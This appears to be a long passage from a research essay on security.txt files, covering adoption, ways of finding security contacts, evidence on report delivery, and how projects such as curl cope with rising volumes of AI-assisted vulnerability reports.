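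Australia's *Information Security Manual*, which sets out security controls for government systems, calls for a security.txt file on an organisation's internet-facing domains. The British National Cyber Security Centre recommends the file in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*.

Chile has a recent cybersecurity law, but few of the organisations it covers publish a file. The law came into force in January 2025, and that December the government designated 915 operators of vital services, such as power companies and hospitals. *The Coverage Gap* reports a search for security.txt on all the operators' known domains. Only 16 operators (1.7%) had a file with a proper Contact line, and none of the four major banks did. This is an early result, since the designation was still recent, but it suggests that a general cybersecurity law won't by itself lead many organisations to publish a file.

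*The Coverage Gap* contrasts the Chilean figure with adherence of over 99% among US federal agencies. The US figure is for an earlier directive, BOD 18-01, which covers email and web security, not security.txt. At most, it is evidence that federal agencies carry out a specific technical order when outsiders can check the result. A scan of all .gov domains would show how many agencies have a security.txt file, and it would be small compared with the crawls of a million sites.

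### Files by default

A hosting company can publish more files in a day than an email campaign is likely to produce in years. Poteat and Li found the same file on 2,025 domains. At the German universities' response rate, it would take about 31,000 emails to get that many files.

A provider's effect on adoption depends on whether it switches security.txt on for its customers or only offers it. Cloudflare only offers it, so each customer still has to hear about the file and decide to use it. DirectAdmin and Plesk let hosting companies decide for all their customers at once, but the published counts don't separate these files from the rest.

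A hosting company could easily measure the effect of publishing the file automatically, because it knows when it switched the file on and which customers later edited or removed it. If it introduced the file for a random half of its customers first, it could also compare how many useful reports reached each half. That comparison would be more informative than the number of files, which rises whenever a company publishes them automatically.

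Whether a default file helps depends largely on whose address it contains. Melvin Elderman, a security officer at SIDN, points out that a small shopkeeper can do little with a technical vulnerability report except pass it to a service provider, which may also be a small business with little expertise. If a shop's platform maintains all the software, a default file can send reports straight to the platform's security team.

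When a customer rents a server and installs their own software, however, the hosting company usually can't fix that software, so the file needs the customer's address. A file created by default may take that address from the account details, which could list a bookkeeper or a web designer who left years ago. Hosting companies would do better to limit default files to cases where they will handle the reports themselves. In other cases, they could ask for a security contact when a customer signs up. Customers are still much more likely to answer that request than an email from a stranger.

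### Reasons not to publish

Some organisations know about the file but have doubts about it. In May 2026, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) wrote to the owners of heavily visited domains that seemed to have no security.txt file, including fedoraproject.org, the main site of the Fedora Linux project. Paul Wouters, replying in a personal capacity on the project's mailing list, noted that Fedora does have a file, but on the subdomain admin.fedoraproject.org. He doubted that anyone had planned this, but said it matched his own feelings about security.txt.

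An administrator who signed as kevin (2026), "speaking for fedora infrastructure", agreed with him. He wasn't sure the project wanted to produce a file for every subdomain, especially as the files would probably all be identical. Fedora also has a security page with contact details, and Wouters pointed out that it is easy to find with a search engine.

The complaint is fair, because a file covers only the domain it came from. A large project may have dozens of subdomains on different servers, and CISA advises organisations to have a file on each. Even with one central file, somebody has to set up a redirect from each subdomain. But Fedora's case is easier to fix than the complaint suggests. A single redirect from the main domain would help most reporters, who are likely to look there first, and the subdomains could be added later.

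Already having a contact page is a weaker reason not to publish the file, because contact pages are of little use in a campaign to notify thousands of sites.

Other organisations have difficulty handling reports once they arrive. The DAX companies named a lack of staff and money as obstacles to disclosure programmes, and one mentioned unclear responsibilities between departments. Some also worried about the number and quality of reports. Elderman warns that an organisation without a working process will create expectations it can't meet. But his minimum is only a monitored mailbox and a policy that promises a preliminary reply within a week. An organisation that can't manage this has a good reason to delay publishing, but people will still find flaws in its systems, and without a contact it may learn of them only from an attack.

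These objections come from a handful of people who chose to answer, so they may not be typical. The KIT survey could give a broader picture. Its online form, *Perception of providing security contact information*, takes about five minutes and allows anonymous answers. The researchers ask owners whether they have heard of security.txt, whether they plan to publish a file, what worries them about it and what would change their minds. They also ask about the organisation's size and sector, so they may be able to tell whether small and large firms hold back for different reasons.

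The survey's results don't appear to be public yet. The response rate will matter as much as the answers, because the survey is aimed at organisations without an obvious security contact and is therefore hard to deliver to anyone who could answer it. Owners who have never heard of the file, or whose general mailbox nobody reads, are the least likely to reply. The survey will therefore probably overstate how many owners considered security.txt and rejected it, compared with how many never considered it.

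## Finding a contact and getting a report delivered

Checking a site for a security.txt file takes less than a minute, but most sites don't have one, so reporters usually have to find a contact another way. A report sent to a published security address is probably more likely to arrive than one sent to a guessed address. But the evidence for this is thin, and no published study seems to have tested it with real vulnerability reports at enough organisations.

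### The reporter's procedure

Suppose a researcher notices that she can open other customers' invoices at shop.example.com by changing a number in the web address. She should stop testing there, because she doesn't yet know what the owner permits, and note the exact address and what she saw. Then she can look for a contact:

1. Request /.well-known/security.txt on shop.example.com, then the old top-level address. If neither works, try example.com.
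2. Check the Expires date. If it has passed, ask who handles security reports before sending details.
3. Confirm that the file covers shop.example.com by checking any Canonical lines and redirects. If the file came from example.com, check that the disclosure policy includes the shop.
4. Read the policy for the systems it covers, the tests it allows and any conditions on publishing the flaw later.
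5. Send the report to the first Contact she is able to use, and encrypt it if the file links to a working key.

Someone reporting a vulnerability who finds no usable security.txt file can search bug bounty platforms for the organisation's name. The staff who read reports there expect them, but they work for the platform and apply its priorities. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) reviewed 15 large reporting efforts in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*. One team had delays and complications when reporting through these platforms, and concluded that a vendor's own contacts might work better for longer discussions.

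Next, she can look for a security page on the organisation's own site. Neef and colleagues did this for the DAX companies by searching for each company's name with the words "vulnerability disclosure". Open-source projects often put the same information in a file called SECURITY.md alongside their code.

Many organisations have no page explaining how to report a security problem. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) identified 177 online services that exposed customers' personal data through links in text messages. Only five had a section on their security policy, and another seven mentioned a way to report privacy problems. For the other 165, the researchers looked for any contact they could use, usually customer service, and found none for 27. At one large American sports retailer, they spent about 15 minutes on the phone explaining the flaw to a representative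 and then a manager, who promised to follow up but never did.

The researcher can also guess security@example.com. Her first message should only ask for the right contact, since she doesn't know who, if anyone, reads that mailbox.

If that fails, she can look up the domain in WHOIS or check its "start of authority" (SOA) record in the domain name system (DNS). Every domain should have an SOA record, which includes an email address for whoever administers the domain's DNS entries. Both often lead to a hosting company. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting providers and web agencies and found that most could be reached and routinely handled such messages. However, they generally saw flaws in a customer's web application as the customer's responsibility, so it makes sense to ask the host to forward the report rather than fix the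 flaw.

The last resort is a national computer security response team, usually called a CERT or CSIRT, which can pass the report on or find a better contact. Such a team can also help when a flaw affects several vendors. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, runs a platform called VINCE for these cases.

National teams are less suited to notifying thousands of website owners. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos cite two campaigns in which national teams proved ineffective at that scale, and earlier research found that owners fixed more flaws when researchers contacted them directly than when a national team did. But *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a later campaign that notified owners indirectly, after which 54% of the vulnerable name servers and 98% of the vulnerable domains were fixed. The gap suggests that a few large operators ran most of the domains, which would make indirect notification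 unusually effective. Large campaigns can also use the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and sends its findings to network owners and national teams.

Reporters have no agreed time to wait before trying the next contact. Danish and colleagues waited 30 days and then telephoned services that hadn't responded. They reached the right team at four services, three of which acknowledged the flaw. A month seems too long when customers' data is exposed, and a reporter could reasonably try a second contact after a few days. Many reporters give the organisation 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, a period that Google's Project Zero team popularised.

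### Lookup tools

A reporter can automate much of this search. The community project disclose.io offers a free beta lookup tool that accepts a domain, an IP address, a software package, a mobile app or several other kinds of identifier. According to the announcement *Lookup.disclose.io is now live*, the tool checks security.txt files, a database of more than 1,500 disclosure programmes, bounty platforms, registration records and SECURITY.md files, and falls back on national response teams. It can also combine sources, for example by using a software package's name to find its code repository, then the organisation that owns the repository, then that organisation's domain and security.txt file.

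The tool ranks contacts mainly by their relationship to the affected system. Contacts that the owner published or authorised come first, followed by whoever operates the system, then related companies and unverified leads, and finally coordinators such as national teams. Each contact also has a confidence label, which *Asset Ownership & Security Contact Lookup*, the tool's main page, explains as follows:

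| Confidence | Typical source | What the reporter should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | security.txt file, official bounty or disclosure page, software registry | Use it directly |
| Medium | Registration or domain records, app store listing | Check it quickly first |
| Low | Guessed security@ address, abuse contact, national response team | Treat it as a starting point |

These labels depend on where the contact came from, not on whether anyone has received a reply from it. An abandoned mailbox in an unexpired security.txt file would presumably still be labeled "high". disclose.io also warns that a result doesn't prove who owns a system or that a disclosure policy covers it.

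In August 2026, disclose.io asked visitors at two security conferences to test lookup.disclose.io, and it published their complaints in *What Vegas Told Us About lookup.disclose.io, and What We Changed* (2026). The tool had attributed an organisation's GitHub page to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and a customer's server to JFrog, which hosted it. In both cases, the report would have gone to a company with no authority over the affected system.

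PowerDNS, a maker of domain name software, complained that the tool sent reporters to HackerOne, which it had stopped using long before. Its security.txt file was current, but the tool gave priority to an old catalogue entry. disclose.io changed the rule within days, so a live, unexpired file now overrides the catalogues if it names the platforms the organisation uses. This is sensible, because an organisation can correct its own file at any time but may not know about the catalogue entry.

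The tool had also wrongly reported that google.com, hackerone.com and bugcrowd.com had no security.txt file. disclose.io fixed that too, but a reporter should still request the file herself before relying on a lower-ranked contact. Catalogues can also be incomplete. disclose.io's list had fewer DAX disclosure programmes than Neef and colleagues found in their own search.

### Sent, delivered, read, answered and fixed

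A report can fail at several points after the reporter sends it. The recipient's mail server has to accept it, somebody has to read it, and somebody has to fix the flaw. Ideally, somebody also replies. A server can accept a message but put it in a spam folder, and an owner can fix a flaw without replying. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes a campaign in which researchers told website owners that their pages exposed secret access keys for online services. One recipient, a supplier to a country's major banks, never replied but cancelled the exposed keys.

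In the same campaign, 58% of the 9,746 emails bounced, but 68.5% of the sites received at least one because the researchers tried about four addresses per site. The two figures are not comparable, since the first is measured per address and the second per site.

Researchers have measured different steps in reaching different kinds of contact. In *Feasibility of Large-Scale Vulnerability Notifications after GDPR*, Soussi, Korczyński and colleagues tested whether addresses existed, without sending messages to them. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq wrote to companies about a weakness that allows online advertising fraud. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) covers letters and emails to website owners about a faulty privacy setting.

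| Study | Contacts | Step measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soussi and colleagues | Conventional addresses, such as abuse@ and security@ | Address exists | 24% of the top million domains |
| Soussi and colleagues | Addresses in SOA records | Address exists | 40% of the top million domains |
| Neef and colleagues | 26 guessed security@ addresses | Delivered, answered | 12 bounced, no completed questionnaires |
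| Neef and colleagues | 10 published security addresses | Answered | 4 completed questionnaires |
| Vekaria and colleagues | Addresses from machine-readable files, contact pages and guesses | Delivered and read, answered | 79.5% delivered and opened, 14% of readers replied |
| *Keys on Doormats* | Several addresses per site | Delivered, fixed | 68.5% of sites received an email, half of the exposed keys were gone from the pages in 14 days |
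| Danish and colleagues | Any contact found by hand | Answered, fixed | 18 answers and 7 fixes from 150 reports |
| *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, via Chen and van der Ham-de Vos | Postal and email addresses found by hand | Fixed | 76% after letters, 34% after emails |

Comparing results from different studies is risky because the flaw itself affects how many systems get fixed. In the review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, when researchers sent the emails themselves, the share of systems fixed ranged from about 2% for badly configured servers behind internet-connected devices to 57% for Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the news for weeks. The sender also matters. When an internet provider emailed its own customers, 75% fixed the problem. Differences that large could easily hide the effect of a better address, so a fair test has to use different kinds of address within the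 same campaign.

### Published and guessed addresses at the DAX companies

The survey by Neef and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to such a test, though only as a by-product. In spring 2023, after two rounds of emails to general addresses, they sent their questionnaire to the security teams of 36 companies. For each company, they looked for an email address in a security.txt file, then elsewhere on the website. They found ten addresses this way and guessed security@ for the other 26.

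Of the 26 guessed addresses, 12 (46%) bounced. The researchers mention no bounces among the ten published ones. Four companies completed the questionnaire in this round, and all four were among the ten with a published address. If the kind of address made no difference, the chance of this would be

$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{36}{4} = \frac{210}{58{,}905} \approx 0.004$$

or about 1 in 280. Leaving out the 12 companies whose messages bounced raises it to about 1 in 50, so luck is still an unlikely explanation.

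The published addresses may not be why companies answered. The questionnaire was about disclosure programmes, and a company that publishes a security address is more likely to have such a programme and staff who can answer questions about it. A company without a programme may have had little to say even if the email reached the right person. Neef and colleagues didn't choose at random which companies to email at a published address, so they can't separate the effect of the address from differences between the companies.

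All 26 guessed addresses were at companies where the researchers had found no published security address. Guessing would probably work better at companies that do publish one, because that address is often security@. The 46% bounce rate therefore probably overstates how much a reporter gains by using a company's security.txt file instead of guessing. The rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 26 addresses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 65%.

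A survey request is also a poor substitute for a vulnerability report. Many security teams state that their address is only for vulnerability reports, and one replied that it wasn't allowed to answer questionnaires. Published addresses might therefore do better with real reports than they did here, though guessed ones might too. The ten published addresses came from both security.txt files and ordinary web pages, so the result at most supports publishing a security address somewhere. It doesn't show that a security.txt file works better than a web page.

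### Evidence from other kinds of contact

Most notification campaigns have used WHOIS contacts, abuse contacts or conventional addresses, according to *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021). These campaigns provide little direct evidence about security.txt, but they show how poor the alternatives can be, since more than half of the emails bounced in some campaigns.

Findlay and Abdou looked up the WHOIS abuse contacts for the domains with a valid security.txt file. They obtained 2,477, and none matched the contact in the site's file. So a reporter who used WHOIS would have written to a different address from the one the organisation had chosen for vulnerability reports. The abuse desk might still have forwarded the report to the security team. Findlay and Abdou didn't send any reports, so the mismatch is evidence that WHOIS often gives the wrong address, but not that reports sent there fail.

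Soussi and colleagues tested far more domains, 4.6 million in all. Their program connected to each domain's mail server, began the exchange that precedes a delivery, and stopped once the server accepted or rejected the recipient, without sending a message. It also tried a random address, because some servers accept any recipient. About a fifth of the top million domains accepted any recipient, which makes it impossible to tell whether an address there exists.

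The researchers tried five conventional names on each domain: abuse, security, webmaster, hostmaster and noc (for "network operations centre"). SOA contacts existed more often than conventional addresses in every group of domains. In the general population of .com domains, 20% had a working SOA contact and 9% had at least one of the five conventional addresses. Among the domains with a conventional address, 68% had abuse@ and only 15% had security@. This makes security@ a bad guess for an ordinary website, even though RFC 2142 reserves that name for security matters.

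An SOA contact is more likely to exist partly because the company running the domain's name servers often fills it in. That company can help if the flaw is in the domain records, but it may know nothing about the website. Soussi and colleagues measured whether a message could arrive, not whether the recipient could act on it.

The advertising study by Vekaria and colleagues is the best evidence that a machine-readable contact helps. Websites that sell advertising publish an ads.txt file, which lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space and may include a contact address. Advertising networks have a similar file, sellers.json. The researchers took addresses from both, and 79.5% of their roughly 1,900 messages were delivered and opened, a higher share than in earlier campaigns. They suggest that the addresses in these files explain the higher share.

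This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The researchers also took addresses from contact pages, and they guessed addresses starting with info@ or support@ when they found nothing else. They first sent test messages to see which addresses bounced, which would raise the delivery rate wherever the addresses came from. The companies also earn money from advertising or spend money on it, so they may have been more attentive than the average website owner to a message about it.

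The replies also give little support to the explanation. Of the 215 replies, 147 appeared to be templates. Publishers and advertising networks, the groups with these files, sent substantive replies to 3.5% and 4.2% of the notifications. Advertisers, whose addresses had to be found elsewhere, did so for 2.9%. The difference is small, and the three groups received different messages at different times.

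### Real reports to domain registrars

*Domijn* (2026), a study of companies that sell .nl domain names, tested the login pages of ten companies and found that eight didn't properly limit how often someone could guess the six-digit code used as a second login step. The researchers reported the flaw to three companies through security.txt, to three through a disclosure page, and to two, which had neither, through a general contact form.

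This design addresses the question more directly than the DAX survey, because the messages were real reports about nearly the same flaw. But groups of three, three and two companies are too small to show whether the channel matters. Even if all three companies with a security.txt contact answered and only three of the other five did, a result like that would happen 36% of the time if the channel made no difference.

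The five companies that had a security.txt file also already differed from the five that didn't, since they included the only two that limited guesses properly. With so few companies this may be a coincidence, or it may be because companies that take security seriously are more likely to publish the file. Such companies would probably also handle reports better, whatever address the reporter used.

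Recipients can be difficult to reach even when a proper security contact exists. As evidence, Neef and colleagues cite a 2023 study by van Hove and colleagues, which also used a real flaw.

### What a campaign gains from the file

For a large campaign, the number of sites with a file matters more than the quality of the contacts. Suppose researchers find 1,000 vulnerable websites, and 1.2% of them, or 12, have a security.txt file. Suppose also that guessed addresses work at 54% of sites, as at the DAX companies, and that every contact in a file works. The number of extra sites reached is

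$$1{,}000 \times 0.012 \times (1 - 0.54) \approx 5.5$$

The campaign would reach about 546 sites instead of 540. In practice the gain would be smaller still, because a program can't easily use a web form, and only 84% of the valid files that Findlay and Abdou found gave an email address.

This calculation gives a much larger result if the file is common. At the adoption rate of the DAX companies in 2025 (35 of 40), 875 of the 1,000 sites would have a file, and the same assumptions would give about 400 extra sites. Researchers who notify large companies should therefore check for the file first. The check is also worth making in an ordinary campaign because it takes only one or two automated requests per site, but nearly all of the messages will still have to be sent through other channels.

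A site's security.txt file may save someone reporting a single flaw an afternoon of searching for a contact, and it lets them read the organisation's rules before sending anything. None of the studies measured the time saved, though it may be the file's main advantage for an individual reporter.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would include only vulnerable sites whose current security.txt file lists an email address. Researchers would randomly assign each site to receive its report at either that address or a guessed security@ address. Because every site would have a file, the two groups would be similar in how seriously they take security, unlike the groups in the DAX and registrar comparisons.

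The experiment wouldn't need many sites to detect a large effect. Suppose the researchers expect delivery to rise from 54%, the DAX figure for guessed addresses, to 80%, roughly the figure from the advertising study. The usual formula for the number of sites in each group gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.54\times0.46+0.80\times0.20)}{(0.80-0.54)^2} \approx 47.4$$

or 48 after rounding up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

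Finding those 96 sites is harder. At 1.2% adoption, the researchers would need about 8,000 vulnerable sites to get 96 with a file. Some of those files give no email address. Nearly half of the rest list a security@ address, so both groups' reports would go to the same mailbox and those sites would add nothing to the comparison. Excluding both kinds of site raises the requirement to about 17,500 vulnerable sites. That is still feasible, since several of the campaigns reviewed by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos found more than 20,000 vulnerable domains.

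Delivery alone would be a weak outcome measure, because some servers accept every message. The researchers could also put a different link in each message to see which recipients opened it, count replies from people separately from automatic ones, and scan the sites daily for fixes. Detecting a rise in the share of sites fixed from 20% to 30% would require about 290 sites in each group, six times as many as detecting an effect on delivery.

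Sites that share a contact address should count as one organisation and go into the same group. Otherwise a platform with hundreds of identical files could dominate the result, and its security team might receive reports through both channels. All reports should also have the same text and sender.

Leaving a site exposed just to preserve the comparison would be wrong. After a week, the researchers could write to the other address at every site that hadn't responded or fixed the flaw, and base the comparison only on the first week. They should use a flaw for which a week's delay does little harm, and leave out sites where attackers are already exploiting it.

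## Handling the reports that a published address attracts

A published security address also attracts people who have nothing useful to report. The work of handling messages varies widely. One website owner noticed hardly any extra spam, while the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, stopped taking reports for a month in 2026 because they couldn't keep up. By then most reports to curl described real problems, so filtering out junk was no longer enough.

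### Harvesting addresses

The fixed location of security.txt files helps senders of junk as much as it helps notification campaigns. Ziyad Edher (2022), in *State of the Security.txt*, describes how somebody could exploit this with a simple script:

1. Collect security.txt files from across the web, or from an existing registry of them.
2. Run an automatic vulnerability scanner on each site that has one.
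3. Forward the scanner's output to the contact in the file, with a PayPal address for the reward.

Edher writes that people do this. If such a script covers 10,000 sites and one organisation in 1,000 pays $100, the sender earns $1,000 for very little work. If each organisation spends ten minutes on the message, together they lose nearly 1,700 hours.

Scanner reports are often wrong because scanners match patterns and nobody checks the matches before sending them. A KrebsOnSecurity reader complained about a report that one of his Linux servers had a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, which runs only on Windows.

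In the "Spam and Spurious Reports" section of RFC 9116, Foudil and Shafranovich warn that a published file makes it easier to overwhelm an organisation with spam, and more likely that people will send scan results without any human analysis. They advise organisations to weigh the benefits of the file against the extra work of analysing reports. They also point out that a report can be malicious, so the security team should be careful with attachments from strangers.

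Foudil told Krebs in 2021 that organisations with a file "are going to get flooded". He called bug bounty programmes "basically a glorified spam filter" and suggested filtering messages by keywords common in scanner output. But he also said that universities, which tend to have many old systems, had received "a ton of valuable reports" through the file. He gave no numbers for the flood or the valuable reports.

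### Removed files and disguised addresses

Poteat and Li found that 5.2% of the sites with a security.txt file, about 390 of 7,506 domains, removed it while staying online. They suggest spam or low-quality reports as a possible reason, but they didn't ask the owners why they removed it.

A more ordinary explanation is that a site can lose the file when it moves to a new host or is redesigned. A platform may also have withdrawn its default file from many sites at once.

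The addresses written as "security [at] example dot org" are similarly ambiguous. Poteat and Li read them as a hint that the owners worried about spam, which seems right, but the owners may not have received any. The disguise is also a poor defence, since anyone harvesting addresses can undo it with one more line of code.

### What recipients report

Two people have written in some detail about what happened after they published a file. Each account is a single case.

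Edher worked at Asana, which makes work management software with millions of daily users. Asana had published its security.txt file a few months earlier and also had a well-paid bounty programme on Bugcrowd. Many of the reports it received were bogus, but general customer support staff read the security@ mailbox first. They directed most people to Bugcrowd and passed only particularly sensitive cases straight to the security team. Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce each submission and forwarded the ones that worked.

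Fewer than 7.5% of reports reached Asana's security team. Edher takes this as a sign that the process works well. It clearly did for the security team, but most of the work had moved to other people, and he doesn't say whether anyone checked the rejected reports for real flaws. The figure also covers everything sent to Asana, so it can't show how much of the junk came from the security.txt file.

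The other account is *Who's Looking at Your security.txt File?* by Mertens (2022), a security consultant who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center. He searched the logs of his own websites and found about 12,600 requests for the file since March 2019, roughly ten a day. Many came from scripts and crawlers, including the vulnerability scanner Nuclei. A bounty directory had listed one of his domains, although he had never offered a bounty. One bounty hunter used the file to report a "critical" flaw in a honeypot, a decoy system built to look vulnerable. However, Mertens saw no "huge increase in spam".

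So programs may read the file often while few people write to the address in it. An organisation could measure how many messages the file brings in by listing an address that appears nowhere else, since anyone who wrote to that address would have got it from the file.

The large German companies surveyed by Neef and colleagues had a better experience. In spring 2023, five of them estimated the share of their reports that were valid. Three said 80 to 100%, one said 60 to 80% and one said 20 to 40%. The volumes were also manageable. Two companies had received between 11 and 100 reports in the past year, and the highest answer was "up to 1,000". Neef and colleagues suspect that organisations expect worse reports than they would get.

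That may be true, but five volunteers are a small sample. Some of the companies in the survey also use bounty platforms, and a company that sees only the reports a platform forwards will find most of them valid. Asana's security team would probably have given a high figure too. The answers also date from before AI-written reports became common.

### curl and AI-written reports

The longest public record of such reports comes from curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on his blog for years, including in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). People reported flaws mainly through curl's HackerOne page, so the figures are evidence about public security contacts in general.

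The project began paying for reports in April 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477, of which 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs and 65% were neither. The bad reports were usually so poor that the team could dismiss them within minutes.

In 2025, the share of submissions confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July, about a fifth of the year's submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", convincing text about flaws that don't exist. In the slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he analyzes one that attributed a flaw to a nonexistent function and included an invented crash and debugging session.

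A well-written false report takes a lot of time to assess. According to Stenberg, each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If only one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours on assessment for every vulnerability it confirms. At the earlier rate of 15%, it spends 10 to 80. Most of the seven team members didn't work on curl full time, and some may have had only three hours a week for it.

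Stenberg ended curl's bounty payments on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. He suspected that money was a large part of the problem. However, HackerOne found no similar rise in report volume at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, so payment alone can't explain curl's increase.

The number of reports dropped substantially at first, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). He returned to HackerOne in March, still without payment, because GitHub lacked features the team needed. The number of reports then rose again, and this time they were good. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that almost every report now involved AI.

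The table also draws on *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), *The pressure* (2026) and *Daniel's week*, his newsletter (October 2026).

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About 7 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | About 2 a week by July, 3 to 4 a week by September | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |
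| May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not given |

The end of the bounty may have deterred some of the slop, but better AI tools are probably the main reason for the change. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, though not all of them had changed their rules in February.

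In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, Rice reports HackerOne's own figures: the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and the valid share held steady at about 25%. That is roughly 5,000 more valid reports in a month and 15,000 more invalid ones. HackerOne sells help with handling such reports, so it benefits if the numbers look alarming.

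Many of the new findings are valuable. Engineers at Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Ignoring AI-assisted reports would have left those flaws in place. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) warmly praises the cooperation between Aisle and curl.

The tools are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers agreed that five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently become stricter about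 what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered this share somewhat.

Of these 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, so a filter designed to catch nonsense would have let nearly all of them through for somebody to read. Ten reports a day at an hour and a half each would take 15 hours, and Stenberg says that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

For all of July 2026, curl's maintainers closed the HackerOne form and ignored security emails, except those from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls this possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no emergency during the break, but he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had gained from it. A company that runs a live service would take a much bigger risk by doing the same, since a flaw in the service may already be exposing customers' data.

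### Filters and the people they turn away

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now rules out both payment and reports by email. The maintainers lose track of emails and can't easily publish them afterwards, which matters to them because they make every report public once they have dealt with it, valid or not. They also ask reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in pages of AI-generated text. The project does have a security@ address, but only for reaching the team about other things. Someone who guesses it will therefore reach the right people in the wrong way, and the message won't bounce to warn them.

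Since 26 October 2026, curl has also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public on GitHub. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports, and accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. This can work for open-source code, which anybody can inspect and fix, but it would be a bad idea for a shop whose website exposes customers' invoices.

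Most organisations have simpler options, and each of them can turn away somebody with a real flaw to report:

| Response | What it reduces | Honest reporters it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Form with required fields | Bulk email and incomplete reports | Notification campaigns, people who can't fill in every field |
| Bug bounty platform | Reports that its staff can't reproduce | People who won't register or accept the terms |
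| List of what is out of scope | Time spent arguing over rejected reports | People with a serious flaw in an excluded system |
| No payment | Reports sent only in the hope of money | Professionals who live on bounties |

Forms used to deter poor reports partly because they were a nuisance to fill in. One of Krebs's readers proposed a page with several CAPTCHAs, or a telephone line on which callers would have to describe the flaw aloud. AI agents can now fill in many forms, so what a form asks probably matters more than how tedious it is. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub tells bounty hunters to prepare a working proof of concept, which the security team can run to check that the flaw is real. AI tools are good at producing these, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *ignore the slop*, so most honest reporters can easily meet the requirement. But somebody who comes across another customer's invoice and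 sensibly stops there may have nothing to run. The form should let that person submit a description of what they saw instead.

Bounty platforms can also limit how many reports an account may send, or require a minimum account age. Stenberg wanted such controls for curl, along with the power to ban people. These limits are hard on newcomers and on a researcher who has found a dozen flaws at once. HackerOne also lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but this does little to stop somebody who can open a new account. The security company Sophos uses a bounty platform, but its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* still describes sorting out duplicates, false positives and out-of-scope reports as a real burden, which AI has made much worse.

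A list of exclusions takes very little effort to write, but many people won't read it. curl's bounty never covered the project's website, but Stenberg still received a surprising number of reports about "information exposure" there, even though the whole site was already in a public repository. The list does make such reports quicker to close, but it can grow too long. One DAX company told Neef and colleagues that outside service providers wanted it to add many exceptions for their systems. Attackers won't respect those exceptions, so excluding types of finding, such as scanner output without demonstrated harm, is safer than excluding whole systems.

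Ending payment could drive away an organisation's best reporters. Of curl's first 69 bounties, 25 went to one person. Stenberg expected the most valued researchers to keep reporting without the money. By late May the project was on course to publish 30 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, compared with about one confirmed a month in the bounty's first five and a half years. That suggests no shortage of findings, but he hasn't reported how many of the earlier researchers stayed. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because refunds and foreign payments would be difficult to handle and partly because a fee would put off people with legitimate findings.

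A small organisation probably needs none of the heavier filters at first. Filters turn away honest reporters from the first day, even if the organisation never gets much spam. Edher expects small security programmes to get little spam, and suggests that one with too much could remove the email address and make contact slightly harder. Mertens's experience is consistent with that. A monitored mailbox and a short list of exclusions are enough to start with, and the organisation can add a form or a platform if the volume of reports requires it.

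## How AI developers can publish a channel for flaw reports

Several large AI developers have a security.txt file, which usually leads to a channel for reporting security vulnerabilities. Outsiders also find other kinds of flaws, such as a chatbot that gives instructions for making a poison or a hiring model that favours men. Most of the files list no contact for these flaws, and some developers' policies exclude them. Adding a contact is easy, but reporters also need to provide different information for these flaws, and their reports sometimes have to reach several companies.

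### The developers' files and policies

The security.txt files of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, each list at least one usable contact. So does Microsoft's, according to *Microsoft (bounty programs)*, a third-party listing. A company's policy determines whether it wants reports about its models' behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analysed the policies of 264 companies that build AI products, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The last column of the table draws mainly on these two studies.

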